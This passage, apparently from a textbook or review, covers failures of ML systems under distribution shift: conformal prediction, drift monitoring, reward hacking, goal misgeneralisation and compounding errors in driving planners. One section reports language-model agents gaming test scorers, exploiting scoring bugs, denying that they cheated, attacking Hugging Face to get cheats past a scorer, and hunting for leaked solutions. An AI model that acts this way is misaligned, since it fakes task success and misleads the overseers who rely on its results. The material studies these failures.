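On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the average selective risk over all thresholds was 1.4% for softmax confidence and 2.1% for the Mahalanobis distance. With new subtypes, the figures were 7.0% and 15.8%. With new classes, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, at 21.9% against 23.8%.

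Recent work largely confirms this. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 19 existing methods on damaged, unusual and redrawn versions of ImageNet pictures. The table shows AUROCs for some of their results, alongside those of Zhang and colleagues for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

| Score | Wrong predictions (Shin and Kim) | Near outliers (Zhang and colleagues) | Far outliers (Zhang and colleagues) |
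|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.554 | 0.743 |

The nearest-neighbour distance is the best of these four at finding far outliers, but no better than chance at finding wrong predictions. The two studies used different networks, which explains some of the difference. On another of Shin and Kim's networks, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.807, still below softmax confidence at 0.853.

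Combining the two kinds of score helps a little. Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, adds a measure of how unusual a picture's features are for its predicted class, ignoring the main directions in which the features vary. It matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests, but raised the average AUROC by less than 0.001 on the network in the table and by about 0.009 on a weaker one. It can't detect an error when the picture looks typical of the wrong class. One existing specialised method, fDBD, beat both CANARY and softmax confidence on CIFAR-100.

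Another way to detect errors is to change a picture slightly, such as by rotating it a little, and check whether the prediction stays the same. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports that, on ordinary pictures, this method detected errors less well on average than softmax confidence in every family of models tested. It also took 8 to 15 times as much computation with one group of networks.

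The check did help when an attacker had manipulated the confidence. It separated pictures with small adversarial changes from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax confidence scored 0.37 because attacked pictures usually had higher confidence than clean ones. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but then changes the label much less often.

Engineers have less evidence to guide their choice of a detector for unfamiliar inputs, because the rankings change with the data. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets and concluded that the detector that ranks best on everyday photographs would probably perform poorly on medical images. The test procedure can also overstate a detector's performance. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that a reported improvement shrank once the researchers held out the outlier dataset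 used for testing.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. Suppose a hospital wants to miss the right diagnosis in at most 10% of cases, and has 999 labelled scans that it didn't use for training.

1. For each of the 999 scans, compute a score: one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
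2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cutoff. In general, with $n$ cases and an error target $\alpha$, the position is $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, which here is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.
3. For a new scan, compute the score of every possible diagnosis and return all those at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.75, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%. A scan with probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2% gets a set of two diagnoses, while one with 97%, 2% and 1% gets only the first.

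The guarantee follows from ranking the new scan's score together with the other 999. If the new scan comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 900, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. The guarantee holds for any classifier, though a bad one will return large sets. Kalita and Singh use the same argument to certify that mild changes to a picture won't alter its predicted label, and their calibration pictures don't need labels.

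The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, so the new case could equally well have been any of the old ones. A new scanner or a change in the patients can break this assumption. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the sets themselves don't show this.

Even without a shift, 90% is an average across all scans. Suppose the set contains the right diagnosis for 95% of easy scans and 70% of hard ones. If a fifth of the scans are hard, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the hospital's share of hard scans later rises to 60%, the average falls to 80%, although the classifier performs as before on each kind of scan. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated the same problem by changing only how common each diagnosis was in the test data.

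If the engineer knows which groups have become more common, giving those groups more weight in the calibration data can help, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains. But if anything might have changed, unlabelled data can't restore the guarantee for each diagnosis. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that the engineer then needs new labels, and about four times as many to halve the tolerated error.

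### Watching a classifier in use

Companies often learn the right answers late or not at all, so they monitor the data that they do have. A drift test compares recent inputs, or the classifier's scores on them, with a reference sample. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_s \big|F_{\text{reference}}(s) - F_{\text{recent}}(s)\big|.$$

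If 20% of the reference predictions have a confidence below 0.8 and 45% of this week's do, $D$ is at least 0.25. The test raises an alarm if a gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested continuous monitoring on classifiers that flag harmful text. The monitor detected the shift in 694 of 800 tests, with false alarm rates of 2% to 10%. It was slowest when the classifier was Llama Guard and users mixed languages, perhaps because the scores hardly changed.

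A drift alarm doesn't mean that accuracy has fallen, as the example of the cow in fog shows. Accuracy can also fall without an alarm. For example, a drift test on blood pressure readings would have missed the 2017 change in the definition of high blood pressure.

Other methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. The simplest uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate, which equals its accuracy if the classifier is still calibrated. Importance weighting measures accuracy on old labelled cases, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such estimates commonly assume that $p(y \mid x)$ hasn't changed.

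This assumption is false for the cow classifier. After the background correlation reverses, importance weighting gives more weight to the old pictures whose cues conflicted, but the classifier got most of those right. Importance weighting therefore estimates an accuracy of 72%, the same as the classifier's average confidence, when the true accuracy is 5%.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimated a detector's error rate by comparing its predictions with the label frequencies in its training data. Most of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, but the method would presumably go wrong if the label frequencies changed.

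When some labels arrive late, an engineer can still calculate bounds on a classifier's accuracy. Suppose it has made 1,000 predictions, and 540 of the 600 with known outcomes were right. Its accuracy is 54% if the remaining 400 are all wrong and 94% if they are all right. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) treats the missing labels as uncertain and estimates a distribution for the accuracy instead of a single number.

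A classifier that is 90% accurate on the first 600 labelled cases may be more or less accurate overall, because the early labels may not be typical. A hospital that biopsies only the patients a classifier flags can measure the classifier's precision, but not how many tumours it missed. The safest remedy is to label a random sample of all cases. With 400 random cases and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

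### Searching for weak subgroups

If the engineer knows which subgroups the classifier might do poorly on despite a good average, she can compare their error rates. Otherwise, a program can search for them, a method researchers call error slice discovery. Some programs try combinations of recorded attributes, such as the patient's age and the type of scanner. Others group pictures with similar features and look for groups with many errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that the search needs held-out data, because networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to find.

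A search through many subgroups will also find some that look bad by chance. If the true error rate is 10% everywhere and the program checks 1,000 separate subgroups of 20 pictures each, about 11 of them will have a measured error rate of 30% or more by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats the results of such searches as candidates, including a subgroup for which one program reported an error rate of 95%. The engineer should test each candidate on fresh data before trying to repair it.

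A real subgroup may still be too broad to explain the errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that does badly on blond men in celebrity photographs. Within that group, errors on young men and errors on men with rosy cheeks may need different repairs. Researchers also test these search programs mostly on simple cases with known answers, such as the water birds on land backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) points out that such tests don't cover failures that depend on how objects in a picture relate to one another.

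## How policies fail by earning reward in unintended ways

A policy trained by reward chooses actions that affect which situations it encounters next. If one action earns more reward than it should, training makes that action more probable, so the mistaken reward becomes a growing share of the policy's experience. A classifier, by contrast, only receives the images that people give it. If 1% of its training labels are wrong, training does not make them more common, and engineers have to search for the subgroups on which it performs poorly.

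Searching through more options makes this worse. Suppose a program compares equally good routes, but the reward for each one is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The route with the highest reward out of 10 will look about 15 points better than it is, the highest of 1,000 about 32 points, and the highest of a million about 49, because the program picks routes partly for their errors. Attackers similarly search for a picture that a network gets wrong, but here nobody intends an attack.

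### A boat that never finishes

Take a boat race that lasts up to 1,000 steps. The designer wants the boat to finish the course, but the reward counts the targets it hits. Completing the course earns 300 points and ends the race. In a lagoon to one side, three targets worth 10 points each reappear every 20 steps, so a boat that circles there earns

$$\frac{1{,}000}{20} \times 3 \times 10 = 1{,}500.$$

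The highest-scoring policy is to circle in the lagoon, and training may well find it before finding one that finishes the course. A boat that steers at random will hit one of three nearby targets now and then, and training makes the turns that led there more probable, but such a boat will almost never complete the whole course. A bonus for finishing would have to exceed 1,200 points to make finishing the best policy. If the time limit were doubled, circling would earn 3,000 points and the bonus would have to exceed 2,700.

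OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The policy learned to steer the boat in circles in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the policy still scored 20% more on average than human players.

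Google DeepMind treats this as a failure of reward shaping, which means paying an agent for steps on the way to a goal because the goal itself comes too rarely to learn from. Shaping can change the best policy unless it is "potential-based". In that scheme the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the share of the course behind the boat, and pays $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a run of $T$ steps the payments add up to

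$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because everything in between cancels. Ignoring the discount, a boat that returns to where it started has earned nothing for the trip. CoastRunners paid for the same targets again and again, so going in circles was profitable.

### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's value under the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and $J_2(\pi)$ its value under the reward used in training. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

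$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In the boat race, $\pi$ is circling and $\pi'$ is finishing.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order. A reward that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. But a robot that cleaned all three rooms would also earn the maximum under this reward, so training on it need not produce a bad robot.

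Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an "open" region, in which every action's probability can move slightly up or down. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a sum over states and actions,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a),$$

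where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value is therefore linear in these visit counts, like height on a flat slope. Two flat slopes over the same ground either rise in the same direction, in which case they rank all points alike, or there is some direction that leads up one and down the other. A small step that way gives a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

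The theorem rules out a simplified reward that is safe across all policies, and it still applies if the designer considers only policies close to the best. It does not cover finite sets, such as the eight ways of choosing rooms in the cleaning example. There, a second theorem says, an unhackable reward that differs from the true one always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a 2026 paper discussed below, adds a missing condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.)

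The theorem also doesn't establish how much a designer stands to lose, or whether training will ever reach the bad policy. The definition is symmetric, so a dishwashing reward also counts as hackable if some policy could solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues give this example and call their definition "arguably too strict". Almost every reward anyone could write is hackable in their sense, so the label is a poor guide to which rewards will cause trouble.

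*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a narrower definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what designers worry about. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already play, and a training reward that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the training reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. The circling boat meets this definition because human players at least try to finish.

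Experiments show that reward hacking is common but not inevitable. Skalse and colleagues cite work in which Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote faulty rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to hacking in five. In some experiments, the training reward and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the training reward keeps rising. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a language-model run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

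### Faulty simulators and altered scores

A boat can earn undeserved reward even if the designer wrote the right reward function. The table compares four failures that can look alike on a training chart.

| Failure | Example | Evidence | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | The boat circles in the lagoon | It earns high reward on real water too | The reward function |
| Faulty simulator | The boat reaches the finish through a wall that the simulator fails to make solid | The same steering earns high reward in the simulator and low reward on real water | The simulator |
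| Tampering | The boat's program writes a high number into the memory that holds its score | The recorded reward exceeds the reward recalculated from the boat's route | Access to the scoring process |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The boat steers skilfully to where the finish used to be | It earns low reward on a new course | The range of training courses |

Engineers often train policies in simulators because real trials are slow and break things. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts the definition of hackability to this case by keeping the reward fixed and comparing policies' values under two models of how the world responds to actions. A simulator is exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, as hackability is for rewards. On small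 sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable simulator.

Tampering is harder to separate from an ordinary wrong reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could penalise tampering if its description of the state included the sensors and the memory that holds the score. In that sense, a failure to penalise tampering is one more gap in the reward. The difference still matters to an engineer, because no change to the formula will help if the agent can overwrite its result.

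### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is specified and scored correctly, but the training situations are consistent with more than one explanation of what earns it. In CoinRun, the video game whose agent learned to run to the end of the level, collecting the coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. The character starts at the left and has to avoid monsters and obstacles.

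In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a policy for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, each with the coin at the far right beside a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the policy still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a 2023 follow-up, *CoinRun*, a standard agent beat its baseline by only 3.63%, and the paper suggests that even this margin may reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

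Going to the coin and going right earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured going to the coin. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it far less often. Such a small change isn't always enough. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, it kept heading for the top right corner even when the researchers placed the cheese at varying spots near that corner. It stopped only when they made the area where the cheese could appear quite large.

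The goal an agent has learned is also easy to misidentify. "Go right" and "go to the wall" both explain the agent's behaviour on ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time, which fits "go right". But the training method also uses a second network to estimate future reward, and its estimate peaked just before the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. The same training run had therefore produced two different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin.

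Is "goal" the right word for what a network does? Langosco and colleagues offer a test that doesn't depend on looking inside it. They compute how probable the agent's path $\tau$ would be if it came from something pursuing a reward, and how probable if it came from a fixed table of reactions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

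Here $R$ ranges over possible rewards, $d$ over possible tables, and $\eta$ gives the prior weight of each. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns low reward and its paths fit the first account better. In a small grid, the test gave a path to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of having been produced by something pursuing a reward. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. The researchers constructed both kinds of path for the test, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

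### What competence adds to a shortcut

The end of the level in CoinRun and the grass behind the cow both accompany the right answer in training, so the systems come to rely on them. More varied data helps in both cases. The problem can also occur without training by reward. Shah and colleagues showed a language model ten dialogues about arithmetic, each with two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still replied "What's 6?"

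A policy that learns the wrong goal can do much more harm than a classifier that relies on grass, because the classifier gives a wrong label while the policy uses everything it has learned to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with one that always used a wrong order, the agent followed it past obstacles and incurred repeated penalties, although it could observe its reward falling. Acting at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map, which did far less damage.

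A policy, unlike a cow classifier, can change the inputs it later receives, so a competent policy can also create the shift that makes it fail. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the environment and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing.

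### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Many language models now train on tasks such as programming, where a test suite supplies the reward, and then work as agents that run commands and edit files. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that models from several developers got impossibly high scores on METR's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up. The models recognised that users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they were trying to get cheats past the scorer of the test they were taking, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises METR and Redwood Research's findings.

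Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often agents take a shortcut that they could have left alone. They asked seven agents to build statistical models and raise the score on a public test set. A hidden test set, without the shortcut, showed whether an improvement was real. In one task, each row of data came from a source such as a user or a device, and the value to predict was

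$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ holds the measured features and $b_e$ is a fixed amount for source $e$ that has nothing to do with them. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of predicting from the features. In the hidden test every source was new, and the lookup was useless.

Two language models judged the runs and classified an average of 57.1% as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%, partly because over half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments. Among the tasks, the lookup task had the highest rate, 82.5%. The rate was only 16.3% on a task whose labels were coin flips, where an honest agent would report that there was nothing to learn.

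Some of these verdicts are debatable. A shop with repeat customers would be right to predict their spending from their past purchases, and in half the runs the instructions only asked for a high score. In the other half, the instructions warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. The hacking rate was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it, so an innocent reading of the task can't explain most of the hacking.

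The score in this test took the place of a reward, but it wasn't used to train the agents, so their behaviour must have come from earlier training or from the instructions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, argues that it came from earlier training. Developers build many programming tasks from the public history of real software, and if they prepare a task carelessly, its files still contain the official solution. An agent that finds the solution passes the tests and earns full reward.

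Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, three times each, after removing the solutions and blocking the network. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, typically after trying to solve the task and getting stuck, and mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut". If that is right, both of this section's mechanisms are at work, because a faulty reward reinforced finding answers in training and the habit carried over to a setting where there were none to find.

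The explanation is plausible, since every model had the same tools and instructions, but Gui infers it from the models' behaviour. The count may also include some innocent searches, because Gui's most serious category covers looking through installed software. An engineer might do that for ordinary reasons, especially since several tasks concerned build or packaging problems.

### Are these just bugs?

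A sceptic could say that reward hacking is a dramatic name for a badly written specification. Robodebt's averaging formula also did exactly what it was designed to do, and its failure wasn't called hacking. There is good evidence that people write rewards badly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues) applied eight simple sanity checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that experts typically design such rewards by ad hoc trial and error.

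The CoastRunners failure was mostly a fault in the reward. The policy was trained only on the score, and a score that rewarded progress round the course would probably have produced a boat that raced. A rule-based program does not search for another way to overcharge people once somebody corrects its averaging formula, but when a designer corrects a reward and trains again, training searches for high-reward behaviour as thoroughly as before and can exploit any errors in the new reward.

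Experiments with language-model agents give more direct evidence that a bad specification is not the whole problem. When Gui removed the loophole, the models kept looking for it. When Prasad and colleagues stated the designer's wishes, the rate of hacking fell by 6.2 percentage points, but the effect varied a lot between models. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. In runs that both judges called hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time.

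The bug may well lie in earlier training tasks that rewarded stolen answers. If so, fixing those tasks would be the most promising repair, but an engineer who finds an agent cheating on a later task could check every line of that task's specification and find nothing wrong.

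## How a policy's errors grow over a sequence of decisions

A policy can have the right goal and still fail, because each action changes the situation it has to handle next. Suppose a policy learns to drive by copying a careful human driver. The human stayed near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from the edge. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the camera shows a view that was rare in training. The next decision is then more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further. The policy's own actions have caused a distribution shift, even though nothing outside the car has changed. The same can happen in aircraft collision avoidance, where each manoeuvre changes where the planes are a second later.

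### One mistake in a thousand

Suppose the car makes $T$ steering decisions. In the situations the human met, the policy picks a different action from the human with average probability $e$ per step. Each step has a loss of 0 if it goes well and 1 if it goes as badly as possible.

Until its first mistake, the policy does what the human would have done, so the error rate $e$ applies. The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is at most $Te$, because adding up the chances for each step can only overstate the total. After the first mistake, the car may be somewhere the human never went, and good results on the human's data promise nothing there. In the worst case every remaining step goes badly, which costs at most $T$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

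$$Te \times T = T^2 e.$$

If the policy errs with probability $e = 0.001$ at each step and a run lasts $T = 100$ steps, the chance of any mistake in a run is at most 10%. A mistake can ruin up to 100 steps, so the policy can lose up to 10 steps per run on average. If each mistake ruined only one step, the average loss would be $Te = 0.1$ steps.

The worst case of 10 occurs when all the mistakes fall on the first step. The policy then has a 10% chance of starting wrongly and makes no mistakes later, so its average error rate is still one in a thousand. If the risk is the same at every step, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps, because many mistakes come late. Doubling the run to 200 steps nearly quadruples this loss, to about 19, while the loss from mistakes that each affect only one step doubles to 0.2.

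Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the $T^2 e$ bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier, and add one for policies that can recover. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

$$uTe.$$

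If the expert can always undo a mistake within five bad steps, $u$ is 5 and the policy loses at most 0.5 steps per run. If the mistake sends the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is $T^2 e$ again.

The two bounds also define $e$ over different situations. In the recovery bound, $e$ is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. A test on recorded human driving can't measure that, so a policy that agrees with the human 99.9% of the time on recordings may do much worse once it is steering.

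### Corrections where the policy goes wrong

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to collect training examples in the situations the policy reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
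4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep whichever policy did best in validation.

If the policy tends to drift left, the second round contains many views from the left edge, each labelled "steer right". The theory guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence performs well in the situations it encounters, if some policy of the chosen kind can fit all the collected data. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

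Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so steering mistakes show up as falls. Ordinary imitation didn't improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and hardly ever showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and it stopped falling after fifteen.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The policy trained only to copy it often got stuck against an obstacle, a situation the expert's examples didn't cover. After its first round, DAgger collected examples from those positions too. It collected too many of them in the early rounds, and results improved slightly when the expert took over some of the time and got Mario moving again.

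DAgger has to put a partly trained policy in control to collect thousands of unusual situations, which an expert must then label. This is harmless in a kart game but dangerous on a public road. A runtime monitor could return control to a person before the errors build up, if it detected the danger in time. Most researchers instead run these policies in a simulator, so their results depend on how the simulated traffic behaves.

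### Good predictions and bad driving

The best evidence on compounding errors comes from planners, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed once other software has located the road users. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,282 hours of recorded human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its open-loop test compares the planner's intended path with what the human driver did, and the planner's choices don't change the recording. Its closed-loop test lets the planner drive the simulated car, so the planner's mistakes affect what it meets next.

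In closed-loop tests, the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or follow rules that make them react. The original results are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, rule-driven traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster planner (imitation) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
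| UrbanDriver (imitation) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

UrbanDriver was by far the best at predicting what the human driver would do, but the rule-based planner drove better. Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute this to closed-loop runs reaching situations that were not in the training data. They also warn that the rule-based planner may have an unfair advantage, because the rule-driven cars around it follow much the same rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because the planner also did better in recorded traffic.

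The Intelligent Driver Model follows the centre of its lane and adjusts its speed to the car in front. Its acceleration is

$$a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2,$$

where $v$ is the current speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the car in front and $s^*$ the desired gap. The designer picks the maximum acceleration $a$ and the exponent $\delta$. With $a = 1$ m/s² and $\delta = 4$, a car at half its target speed with twice the desired gap accelerates at about 0.7 m/s². If the gap shrinks to half the desired one, the car brakes at about 3 m/s². A car that has drifted a little gets the same sensible instruction as before, because the formula doesn't depend on having seen that position in training.

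Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, showed that open-loop scores are a poor measure of driving ability. They trained a small network, PDM-Open, that received the centreline of its route and the car's own recent motion but no information about other road users. It got the highest open-loop score of any planner they tested, 86 out of 100, but scored 50 to 54 in closed-loop tests. In one run, it began extrapolating its own errors after half a second of simulation and eventually left the road.

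For example, adding the car's past two seconds of motion to a version of the network without the centreline raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but cut its closed-loop score in rule-driven traffic from 51 to 38. A likely reason is that human drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing, so past motion predicts the next action well in recordings. When the policy is driving, its past motion includes its own mistakes, which it then continues. If so, past motion is a shortcut like the grass behind the cow, except that the policy's own actions break the correlation.

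Dauner and colleagues then improved the rules. Their planner, PDM-Closed, generates 15 candidate paths at each step by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming that everyone else on the road keeps a constant speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score. If the best candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard. PDM-Closed scored 92 in rule-driven traffic and 93 in recorded traffic, compared with 72 and 73 for the best learned planner in the comparison.

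The planner succeeded with two advantages that a real car wouldn't have. The simulator gave it exact maps and the true positions of other road users, and its formula for choosing between candidates closely resembled nuPlan's scoring formula. The planner couldn't change lanes, but this hardly affected its score.

### Blocked lanes and jaywalkers

A planner that never changes lanes can score 92 only if the test seldom requires a lane change. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 harder situations, for *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024). They added roadworks, crashed cars, parked vehicles and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, and gave some cars destinations that required a lane change. No planner had trained on these scenes. The table shows four of the eight planners. The last two columns cover only the 30 lane-change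 scenes.

| Planner | Ordinary scenes | interPlan | Reached the right lane | Avoided collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 | 0% | 100% |
| Intelligent Driver Model with lane changes (rules) | 75 | 31 | 52% | 80% |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 | 33% | 93% |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 4 | 30% | 47% |

PDM-Closed had the best score, 42 out of 100. It could drive slightly to one side of the lane's centre, which got it past some of the obstacles. It never reached the right lane in the lane-change scenes, but still scored 62 on them because it avoided collisions and the formula also credits safety and comfort. At accident sites it stopped behind the wreck and scored zero. It also did worse with jaywalkers than the plain Intelligent Driver Model, since it judges speeds by looking only two seconds ahead. In two scenes it reacted too late to avoid a collision, and in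 another it swerved past pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting.

The learned planners made more varied mistakes. Several hit other cars or left the road, and one often stopped for no good reason and got stuck. PDM-Open got past a parked car once, but only because it failed to follow a bend in the lane.

Hallgarten and colleagues concluded that both types lacked the understanding to handle rare situations. A later result suggests that the rule-based planner's main problem was that it lacked some manoeuvres. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extended PDM-Closed to look for a new route at every step, consider neighbouring lanes and allow it to relax some traffic rules when its way is blocked. The extended planner scored 72 on interPlan. The team's best learned planner, which uses a small language model, scored 40, and a combination of the two scored 74.

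The jump from 42 to 72 shows that engineers can repair many long-tail failures once they have identified them. It is weaker evidence about situations nobody has listed yet, because interPlan had been public for some time and the new rules address the gaps it revealed. The improved planner also isn't purely hand-written, since some of its candidate paths come from clusters of human driving.

### What practice adds

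A policy trained by reward learns from the situations its own actions create, so its errors should compound less. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a policy that learned from 500 million simulated steps in nuPlan. The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100 on Val14, a set of 1,118 ordinary nuPlan scenes.

| Driver | Trained on | Recorded traffic | Rule-driven traffic |
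|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | nothing (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL | reward | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 |
| Recorded human path | – | 93.5 | 80.3 |

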